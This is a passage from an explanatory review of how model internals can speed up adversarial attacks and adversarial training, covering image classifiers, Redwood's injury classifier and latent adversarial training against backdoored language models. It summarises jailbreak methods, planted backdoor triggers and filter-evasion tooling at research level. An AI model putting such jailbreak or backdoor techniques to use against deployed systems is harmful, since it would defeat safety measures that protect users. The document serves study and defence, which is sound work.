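| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

The last row shows how much the choice of baseline matters. AutoAttack, which uses no intermediate layers, had already brought that network's accuracy down to 1.35%, so LAFEAT seems to expose a strong defence as worthless only when it is compared with PGD. LAFEAT lowered accuracy by just 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points more than AutoAttack on the 12 defences that kept more than 43% accuracy, and by 0.22 to 2.26 points more on the eight weaker ones.

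Yu, Gao and Xu tested all 16 combinations of four improvements on 14 defences to find out which parts of the attack mattered. The improvements were the inner classifier, the scaled loss, the shrinking steps, and aiming for each wrong class. The attack beat AutoAttack on all 14 defences with all four improvements, but on only nine without the inner classifier. Adding the inner classifier always reduced accuracy more than adding any other improvement. However, PGD had overestimated the accuracy of seven of the 14 defences by at least 19 points. The inner classifier also comes with a search over $w$, so part of its benefit may come from having more attempts at each image.

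The inner classifier made much less difference on a network they trained themselves with ordinary PGD. The network's accuracy was 47.06% under a 100-step PGD attack, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the inner classifier, and 41.05% under LAFEAT with it. Almost all the improvement over PGD came from changes that require no knowledge of the intermediate layers.

The evidence on speed is also mixed. On four defences, LAFEAT often found its successful examples in orders of magnitude fewer steps than PGD or the strongest part of AutoAttack. But on the hardest images, where it runs its full search, LAFEAT can take more computation than AutoAttack. It uses up to 6,000 forward passes, compared with about 8,300 for AutoAttack, but each LAFEAT step also needs a backward pass, which brings its total to 12,000. AutoAttack's total is lower, at 9,727 according to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed,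 Yehudai and Shamir, 2024), because most of its forward passes belong to a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

These figures don't include training the inner classifiers. This adds little work when testing a finished network, since the attacker trains the classifiers once and can use them on every image. In adversarial training the network keeps changing, so the developer would have to keep updating the classifiers too.

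### MALT: choosing which mistake to cause

A classifier with 1,000 classes can get an image wrong in 999 ways. Attacks that aim for one wrong class at a time are strong but slow, so AutoAttack tries only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and her co-authors pointed out that these may not be the easiest to reach. Their method, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), estimates how far away each wrong class is:

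$$d_j = \frac{z_\ell - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_\ell \rVert}$$

Here $\ell$ is the class the network currently predicts and $j$ is a possible target. The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast that gap can close as the input changes.

For example, suppose the logit is 10 for panda, 8 for gibbon and 4 for teapot. If the denominator is 1 for gibbon and 6 for teapot, the distances are 2/1 = 2 and 6/6 = 1. The network gives gibbon a much higher probability than teapot, but an attacker can switch the label to teapot with a change half as large as the one needed for gibbon.

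For a linear classifier, this formula gives the exact length of the smallest change that produces a tie between the two classes. Melamed and colleagues argue that deep networks are nearly linear over the short distances between images and their adversarial examples. They moved test images in small steps to the edge of the permitted region and measured how much the gradient changed. It changed very little in random directions. The total change was larger in the adversarial direction, but a linear approximation still closely matched the logits. They also proved a form of near-linearity for two-layer networks trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

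MALT computes the distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and picks the nearest nine. It then attacks each with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In two ImageNet examples, the successful targets had the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, so AutoAttack never tried them. The table gives the maximum number of passes per image for MALT and for the four parts of AutoAttack.

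| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with no target class | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD aimed at nine classes | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB aimed at nine classes | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square (black-box) | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The predicted speedup is therefore 5.1 times. On five robust ImageNet classifiers, the measured speedup was between 4.9 and 5.2 times. It was lower on four CIFAR-100 classifiers, between 3.4 and 3.9 times, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it succeeds, and fewer CIFAR-100 images went through all four parts. MALT found adversarial examples for every image on which AutoAttack succeeded, and for a few more images on eight of the nine classifiers.

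Almost all of the fivefold speedup, though, came from dropping the other three parts of AutoAttack rather than from choosing better targets. On one ImageNet classifier, Melamed and colleagues also ran the same APGD attack against the nine classes with the highest logits. This left 59.94% of images correctly classified, compared with 59.90% for all of AutoAttack and 59.84% for MALT. MALT's targets therefore fooled the classifier on five more of the 5,000 test images than the highest-logit targets did, and finding them took 100 extra backward passes per image. The choice of loss also mattered more than the choice of targets, since replacing MALT's logit-based loss with cross-entropy raised accuracy under attack from 59.84% to 60.52%.

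Other researchers have also found parts of AutoAttack unnecessary, so although it is a good test of an attack's strength, it is easy to beat on speed. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attributes most of the accuracy loss to the two APGD attacks, which together take 2,000 passes, about as many as MALT. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was much less effective than the other attacks.

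MALT supports Nitishinskaya's suggestion that a low-level regularity, here near-linearity, can lead to adversarial examples even if nobody understands it. Using MALT doesn't require knowing why the teapot class is closer than the gibbon class. But MALT uses only the logits and their gradients, not activations, features or circuits, so it is at most a borderline case of using a model's internals.

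MALT is also poorly suited to adversarial training. A ten-step PGD search takes 20 passes, while MALT's default settings use 100 just to rank the targets. Those extra passes are reasonable in a test that uses thousands per image, but in training they would make the inner search several times slower. A developer could rank fewer classes, but would lose some of the small benefit.

### Stronger searches that ignore the internals

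Attacks that use only the output have continued to improve. Xie and colleagues proposed a loss equal to the highest wrong class's probability minus the correct class's probability. They report that, on 29 classifiers from a leaderboard of robust models, it outperformed the other individual attacks they tried, including ones that use the logit margin. The gradient of this loss also vanishes when a network is completely certain, so its success suggests that saturation isn't the main obstacle to attacking these classifiers. Xie and colleagues list LAFEAT among earlier attempts at a faster attack but didn't include it in their comparison.

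Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of attacks to get the most out of a fixed number of passes. They chose the combinations using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. They judged each attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation sizes, to the best results from their whole pool of attacks. With a limit on the change to each pixel, as in the LAFEAT and MALT experiments, a combination using 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on nine of the 13 test defences, and one using 12,000 did so on ten. With a limit on the overall length of the perturbation, a combination using 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13.

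None of the seven attacks in the pool uses an intermediate layer, so this comparison doesn't show whether LAFEAT would add anything. It still provides a better baseline than AutoAttack, because the number of passes is adjustable. Someone testing whether internals make a search faster could give that search and the baseline the same number of passes and compare the results.

### Language models

Knowing a model's circuit for a task doesn't automatically speed up a search for adversarial examples. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, predicts three-letter acronyms. They first identified the circuit for this task, then searched for inputs that cause errors by following the gradient of an ordinary margin loss on the output. They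 used the circuit only afterwards, to find the components that caused the errors.

Internals can also guide the search itself. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports that its best method jailbroke four chat models on 80–91% of harmful requests, compared with 0–85% for a version of GCG. It also reports that the method took seconds or minutes, while existing methods often take hours. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and GCG was the only main baseline, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger models or against stronger searches.

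## Can people use knowledge of a network to find its failures by hand?

A person who knows what a network's features respond to can sometimes guess an input that will fool it. If an image classifier uses the same feature to detect a shark's teeth and the stitching on a baseball, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale might make it classify the whale as a shark. The person proposes a few such inputs for a stated reason and checks each with a single forward pass, whereas PGD and other automated searches may need thousands of passes to find an input that nobody can explain.

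### From a feature to a pasted image

The baseball example is real. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found it in GoogLeNet, the same classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon. An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of a network responds to. To make one, they ran a million training images through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they used feature visualisation to generate a picture, adjusting the pixels until the layer's activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the average. The pictures resemble fur and animal heads in one region of the map, and water or printed text in others.

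The pictures show what activates a feature, but not how the feature affects the answer. Carter and colleagues therefore estimated how much each activation vector $h$ contributes to the logit $z_c$ of class $c$:

$$a_c = h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

To see what separates two similar classes, they compared these contributions and looked for pictures that seemed out of place. The picture for one feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" showed something like red stitching. The feature seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but it contributed most to "baseball". They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer changed to "baseball".

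Here is how this could happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the whale's logit is 2 higher than the shark's, and the small baseball raises the feature's activation by 4. If the gradient is 0.6 for the shark's logit and −0.1 for the whale's, the shark's logit rises by 2.4 and the whale's falls by 0.4, putting the shark ahead by 0.8. A larger baseball also activates features specific to baseballs, so the baseball's logit overtakes both.

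The same reasoning suggested pasting part of a steam locomotive into pictures of snorkellers, because the network seemed to use its locomotive detector to recognise scuba divers' air tanks. Noodles pasted beside a frying pan pushed the answer towards "wok", though less strongly. Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten such patches on 1,000 images. The patches produced the intended wrong answer on about two in five images, and on about half when the researchers picked the best corner and size for each image.

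Two in five is a good result for a guess that a person made by looking at pictures, and it suggests that the person read the features roughly correctly, but it's a poor result for an attack. Carter and colleagues say that patches from an ordinary gradient search work far more reliably, and that a different approach would probably be better for finding such failures systematically. An atlas also takes between several minutes and several hours to compute. Somebody then has to browse it, and will find nothing for many pairs of classes. But the atlas showed the researchers a kind of failure that they hadn't known to look for.

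### Putting labels on neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used words instead of pictures. They described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water or river) and not blue", and measured how well the formula matched the neuron's behaviour on images in which people had labelled every object and colour. The score was the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

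Here $N$ is the set of pixels where the neuron is highly active and $C$ is the set the formula covers. If the neuron is active on 100 pixels, the formula covers 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A program built the formulas by adding one concept at a time and keeping the ten best formulas at each step. Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the long formulas matched the neurons only loosely.

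They were still good enough to suggest attacks. In a network that classifies scenes, the neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the network classify it as "clean room".

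The blue water also fooled several other networks, while the igloo fooled only the network whose neurons had been examined. A failure that many networks share probably comes from their training photographs, so someone could have found it by studying the photographs. The igloo is better evidence that knowing a network's internals helps, because nothing about corridors or clean rooms would lead anyone to try an igloo.

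The method also worked on a text model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron detected the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the model more likely to predict "contradiction". Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, the model correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" followed. Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, and the model predicted a contradiction.

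Mu and Andreas give individual examples but no success rates, so it's unclear how many guesses a person would need. They also warn that a formula doesn't prove what a neuron causes, and that a network may use a concept even if no neuron was labeled with it. The formulas can only contain concepts that somebody annotated in the images.

Labelling parts of a network by hand can also reveal failures that remain after training for robustness. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), people labelled components of a classifier's activations to find features that it wrongly relies on, such as graffiti for freight cars. Using an image generator to add these features to other pictures changed the answers of a classifier trained for robustness.

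People who have found the neurons that cause a failure may be able to fix it without adversarial examples. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a network trained on images with text added to them. The network scored 69.9% on ordinary images but 58.8% on images with misleading text. Removing neurons that an automatic labeller had described as text detectors recovered part of the difference.

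Circuits can guide people in a similar way. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The circuit works largely by detecting which name occurs twice and suppressing it. The researchers therefore tried repeating the correct name too, which produced adversarial examples. They admit that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. Relying on a circuit can also lead people to overlook failures, because it describes the model only approximately. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for sentences on which this circuit and the full model differ most, and the worst cases involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace.

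### Starting from an attack

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, worked in the opposite direction. They first let a gradient search find a patch that fools the classifier, and then looked at the patch for ideas. Most adversarial patches look like noise, which gives a person little to go on. To get recognisable shapes, they changed the activations inside an image generator instead of changing the pixels directly. The search minimises

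$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{target}\big) + R\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the generator's activations, $A$ produces the patched image, $C$ is the classifier, $y_{target}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $R$ is a penalty that discourages fine-grained noise. The average runs over source images $x$, transformations $t$ such as changes in viewing angle, and positions $l$. A patch therefore has to work on many photographs and in many places, which makes it more likely to contain something general about the classifier.

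Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained brightly coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that a natural object with coloured circles would have the same effect, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

Pasting in a natural image tests the explanation, because a synthetic patch might work because of a faint pattern that people can't see, and a photograph of a real traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern. But the evidence is selective. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural images, and they showed results for the six photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen image worked best.

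This approach can find failures that depend on the original image. Patches that make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies look different from those that make it mistake bees for flies, whereas visualising the "fly" class gives the same pictures in both cases. There was no evidence that feature visualisation suggested useful patches for making the classifier mistake Indian elephants for African elephants. However, the search manipulates only the generator's internals. It needs only the output gradient from the classifier, so the person learns about the classifier from a blind attack.

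*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates the guessing with a method that does use the classifier's activations, called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). For each pair of classes, SNAFUE generates ten synthetic patches and records the activations they cause in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It compares these with the activations caused by 265,457 ordinary images and picks the 300 most similar, leaving out images that themselves look like the target class to the classifier. It then pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that work best.

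Using activations to choose 300 candidates reduces the forward passes needed to test them on each pair of classes to 15,000. Pasting all 265,457 candidates into all 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million. The method also needs one pass per candidate to record its activations, but it can reuse these for every pair. Generating the synthetic patches takes most of the remaining time. A fairer baseline than testing every candidate would choose the 300 by comparing the classifier's output probabilities, which would need no access to inner layers.

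SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine of the earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks that its developers knew of. They also paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 images that SNAFUE selected for these pairs, 3,451 (6.9%) caused the intended error in at least half of the attempts. The share was higher, at 10.4%, for patches cut from pictures of the target class, but those errors are less surprising. An envelope with a carton pasted onto it does contain a carton, whereas SNAFUE found that pasting a cat onto an envelope also makes the network classify the image as a carton.

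SNAFUE did much worse when the two classes were unrelated. For 100 pairings of clothing with traffic objects, only one of the 1,000 natural images it selected fooled the classifier at least half the time. The synthetic patches usually did, so the classifier could make these mistakes.

### Can people recognise a planted flaw?

Successful examples don't show how many failures a method misses, because nobody has a complete list of a network's failures. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created 12 known failures by planting backdoors, which they call trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. The trigger for four of them was a small pasted picture, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". For another four, it was an image's overall style, such as the texture of jellybeans. For the last four, it was a natural object,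 so that a fork anywhere in a photograph could make the network answer "cicada".

The researchers used nine methods to generate pictures of what might trigger each wrong answer. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined. For each backdoor, participants had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, participants were right 49% of the time. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

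People did worse with visualisations of inner neurons than with visualisations of the output neuron for the wrong answer. To choose the inner neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and took the ten that most increased the logit of the wrong answer. They suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across several neurons, and that individual neurons also respond to many irrelevant things. The best methods included the two based on image generators, which use only the gradient of the output, and SNAFUE, which uses inner activations to select natural images.

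They also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the answer. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even though they had the advantage of receiving images that already contained the trigger and only had to highlight it.

The test was easier than a real search in some ways, because participants saw the correct answer among the options and planted flaws tend to be stronger than those a network learns by accident. But the participants were members of the public who saw a handful of pictures, and an expert who could run further tests might do better.

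Experts got that chance in a competition the following year. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, beat the 49% record. Entrants could also use any method to try to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | What guides the search | Secret triggers identified |
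|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Gradients at an inner layer, compared with those of a clean network | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Output loss, and differences from a clean network's answers | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Output loss, followed by captioning and redrawing of the patch | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Output neuron of the wrong answer | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Output loss, followed by matching of inner activations | 1 of 4 |

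TextCAVs makes the most direct use of the network's internals. It uses CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a common space, to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v$ in the network's activation space. It then computes $v \cdot \nabla_h z_c$, which measures how much the logit of class $c$ would rise if the activations moved towards "carrot". A person can test a new word immediately, without collecting images. But RFLA-Gen2, which relies mainly on the network's outputs, identified the same four triggers.

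Both these entries compared the network with a version that had no backdoors. This makes a planted flaw stand out, but a developer looking for accidental flaws usually has no flawless version to compare with. Style triggers also remained hard to find. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a later competition in which entrants had to reconstruct triggers in models that forecast time series.

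### Redwood's experiment with injurious text

The best-known attempt to speed up people's searches for training data comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a story-writing model that never writes an injury to a character. One language model proposed a sentence to follow a three-sentence story excerpt. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the system discarded sentences that scored above a threshold. An adversarial example was a text that clearly described an injury but received a low score.

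They first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 texts, most of which contained no injuries. Then they ran three rounds of adversarial training, each using examples from a different source.

| Round | Source of examples | Examples for training | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors working without special tools | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | Paraphrases by GPT-3 of examples from round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
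| 3 | Contractors using a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first and third rounds, contractors could submit a text once its score fell below 5% if they believed it still contained an injury. The last column shows how often the final labels agreed. Many attempts were harmless or ambiguous texts that the classifier had been right to accept. The researchers trained on these too, with the correct labels. To keep the comparison fair, they removed one ordinary text from the training set for every adversarial one they added.

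The rewriting tool helped contractors revise an injurious text to lower its score. It highlighted the tokens likely to affect the score most. When contractors clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. In one example, a man slashes at a boy with a blade, and the list includes "scythe", "machete" and "spear". Contractors could also edit the text freely.

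To measure how much the tool helped, the researchers timed contractors attacking the baseline and the final classifier with and without it, using much stricter thresholds, near 0.2%. The table gives the average time per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
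| After three rounds of training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool made contractors about 1.5 times faster on the baseline and 1.7 times faster on the final classifier. The intervals don't overlap in either row, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small compared with the speedups from automated searches. At these rates, finding 1,000 examples against the final classifier would take 733 hours without the tool and 433 hours with it. Training had a slightly larger effect than the tool, roughly doubling the time needed with the tool and multiplying the time without it by 2.2 (95% interval 1.5–3.5).

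The researchers also checked whether the remaining failures were less serious. One of them rated ten tool-assisted examples against each of the four classifiers, from 1 for no injury to 10 for a specific and extremely severe injury, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. The ratings tended to be lower for classifiers trained on more kinds of attack. The worst of the ten that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father was dead. This is weak evidence because it rests on one person's judgement of 40 texts. Team members who attacked the classifiers themselves also found more explicit injuries than the contractors had.

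On ordinary stories, training made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 new texts, 2,447 contained injuries. The baseline and the later classifiers each missed two of these, and the first-round classifier missed three. They missed so few mostly because the thresholds were strict, which also made the classifiers reject about a quarter of harmless texts. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a large improvement. An estimated 3.0 in 100,000 accepted sentences were failures for the baseline, compared with 2.2 for the final classifier, and both uncertainty intervals extended down to zero.

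Redwood later decided its first announcement of these results had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier with no detectable failures, but the classifier made mistakes even on randomly sampled stories. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough for the filter to accept it.

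Redwood also found that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted texts as harmless, although most texts of this kind contained injuries. One possible reason is that contractors had instructions to push the score as low as they could, which led them to write borderline cases instead of graphic ones. Many also reused the same few tricks, because Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of this attack. Redwood still considered the tool strong and guessed that it would save more time on graphic examples.

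### Did the tool give contractors any understanding?

The tool in Redwood's experiment on high-stakes reliability revealed very little about the classifier's internals, so the experiment does not directly support Nitishinskaya's proposal. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, by Casper and colleagues, nevertheless cites it as a case where interpretability tools helped people produce inputs for adversarial training.

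The highlighting showed the size of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each token's embedding. HotFlip uses almost the same information to decide which characters to change. Another language model suggested replacements that would fit the gap, and the tool listed them in order of the classifier's score. Anyone who can query the classifier could produce such a list by trying each word. Neither aid shows which features the classifier uses or why "scythe" might lower the score when "blade" doesn't. A contractor could succeed just by clicking yellow words and picking from the top of the list.

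The highlighting does tell a person something about how the network processes a particular text, so this standard might seem too high. Contractors also developed tactics that worked repeatedly, which is a kind of practical knowledge about the classifier, but they could have learned those tactics from the scores alone. Redwood didn't test the two aids separately, so nobody knows whether the highlighting saved any time. The poor results of saliency methods on planted flaws give some reason to doubt that it did, although those methods had a different task and were used on images.

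Redwood showed that people and a gradient-guided search can work well together. The program finds changes that lower the score, and the person makes sure that the text still describes an injury, which no program available to Redwood could do reliably. To test the value of internals, one would have to give a second group of contractors both the original tool and descriptions of the classifier's features, and see whether they were faster than the group with only the tool.

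### What automated testers have changed

Redwood also tried to replace the contractors with a language model, but this failed. The main difficulty was that no program could determine whether a text really contained an injury. The researchers reasoned that if a model could judge this better than the classifier, they should use that model as the classifier. They therefore rewarded the attacking model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. But the attacking model often produced harmless texts that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and its output became repetitive.

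Language models have since become good enough to take over much of this work. In Rajeev and colleagues' experiment on maths problems, models ran the whole search. Maths suits this method because the problems have known answers, so the model that judges the answers needn't be better at maths than the model under attack. People no longer had to look for failures, but they still had to check by hand whether the altered problems kept their meaning.

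Researchers have also automated the step from features to inputs. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) presents a program that measures how each neuron in CLIP affects the output through later layers and describes that effect in words. Many neurons represent several unrelated concepts, as the igloo neuron did. The program looks for concepts that share neurons with the name of a class and uses them to mass-produce images that CLIP misclassifies. Carter and colleagues had found such coincidences by browsing an atlas.

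This removes much of the human labour that made hand-built attacks slow. The attacking models used by Rajeev and colleagues, and the one trained for *Seirênes*, find failures without any information about the target's internals. To be useful, descriptions of a network's features would now have to help an automated tester find failures faster than it does from the target's answers alone. Redwood's comparison with unaided contractors can't show whether they would.

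## Can training perturb the internals instead of searching for inputs?

A fast search doesn't help if nobody can construct the input that makes a model fail. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the extreme example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Even an adversary who understood this model perfectly couldn't write the input that triggers the failure, so adversarial training would never remove the failure. If somebody later published the factors, the model could start to misbehave.

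Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's task easier by requiring only a description of a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input and set two conditions. If the model would behave badly on some pseudo-input, the adversary should find one easily. It should also be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, which rules out descriptions like "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", since no model could behave acceptably on that one. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

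Hubinger preferred to weigh descriptions by probability instead of banning some of them. His penalty multiplies the chance that the described situation arises in use by the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and the model would fail in half of such cases, the penalty is 0.0005. If failure is certain but the situation has only a one-in-a-million chance of arising, the penalty is 0.000001. Without an input to run, the overseer has to look inside the model to estimate how it would behave, and Hubinger expected success to depend heavily on the tools for doing so.

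Researchers have built and tested a form of this idea called latent adversarial training (LAT). The adversary changes the network's activations as if the situation had occurred, instead of describing the situation in an input. In the RSA-2048 example, some layer must carry a signal that the factors are present, and the adversary can turn on that signal without factoring anything. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn, whose post on LAT appeared in 2022. Researchers had also trained image classifiers this way since at least 2018, but mainly as a low-compute defence against small changes to pixels.

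### How latent adversarial training works

The trainer first chooses a layer and treats the network as two parts. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns the input into that layer's activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns the activations into the output. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i}\; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

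This is ordinary adversarial training, except that $\delta_i$ is added to the activations instead of the input and $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the whole perturbation. PGD starts from the activations of an ordinary prompt. After a few steps, the trainer holds $\delta_i$ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the perturbation.

For example, suppose a backdoored chatbot has a hidden unit $h$ that is 1 when a secret trigger is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The logit for a harmful answer is $8h - 3$, which gives a probability of 4.7% without the trigger and 99.3% with it. The trainer doesn't know the trigger, but the gradient with respect to $h$ is 8, so PGD raises $h$ on an ordinary prompt. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the logit rises to 1 and the probability of a harmful answer to 73%, which exposes the backdoor.

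Training may not remove the failure, though. Suppose the update cuts the weight on $h$ from 8 to 4. The probability of a harmful answer falls to 27% under the perturbation, but it is still 73% with the real trigger. If $\varepsilon$ were 1, the perturbation would have the same effect as the trigger, so a model that withstood one would withstand the other. But the trainer has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing how strongly the real trigger changes the activations.

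A very large $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve this. An adversary with no limit on its perturbations could make any model produce any output, especially by perturbing the last layers, where it could directly raise the logits of the target words. No model could then satisfy Christiano's second condition.

### Untargeted, targeted and embedding-level versions

The objective above is untargeted. The adversary lowers the probability of the right answer, and any wrong answer will do, including nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead gave the adversary a specific harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ to aim for:

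$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

The trainer then teaches the model to give the harmless answer $y_i$ under the same perturbation. This requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, but not of the prompts that would trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the activations for the prompt's tokens, and got the best results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary conversations or penalised changes in its answers to harmless prompts. They found that untargeted LAT worked about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

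In continuous adversarial training (CAT), $f_\theta$ is only the table that turns tokens into embeddings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\left\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\right\}$$

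Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful prompt, and $\delta^*$ is the permitted perturbation that makes the harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely. The first term rewards the model for preferring the safe answer $y$. The second rewards normal answers $y_u$ to normal prompts $x_u$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

All three versions change the network's internals but require almost no knowledge of them. The adversary follows the gradient of the output loss, and people choose the layers and the limit mostly by trial and error.

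### Tests on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues tested whether untargeted LAT protects a model from failures that its developers haven't thought of. They planted backdoors in several models and then trained the models further on clean data, which contained none of the triggers. This further training used LAT, perturbations of the input or embeddings, or random perturbations of the activations.

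Their image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors, four set off by a pasted patch and four by a natural object. They also tested it against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. For each method, they tried several perturbation sizes and plotted robustness against accuracy on clean images. LAT gave the best combinations of the two throughout. It improved the area under the curve of best results by 68% more than input perturbations did, both for the unseen attacks and for the patch backdoors, but by only 1.5% more for the natural-object backdoors. Training on pixel perturbations made most versions of the network more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

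The advantage was much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on Redwood's human-written adversarial texts. LAT, applied to the third of 24 layers, improved the same measure by 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did. For eight planted backdoors, the difference was 1.0%.

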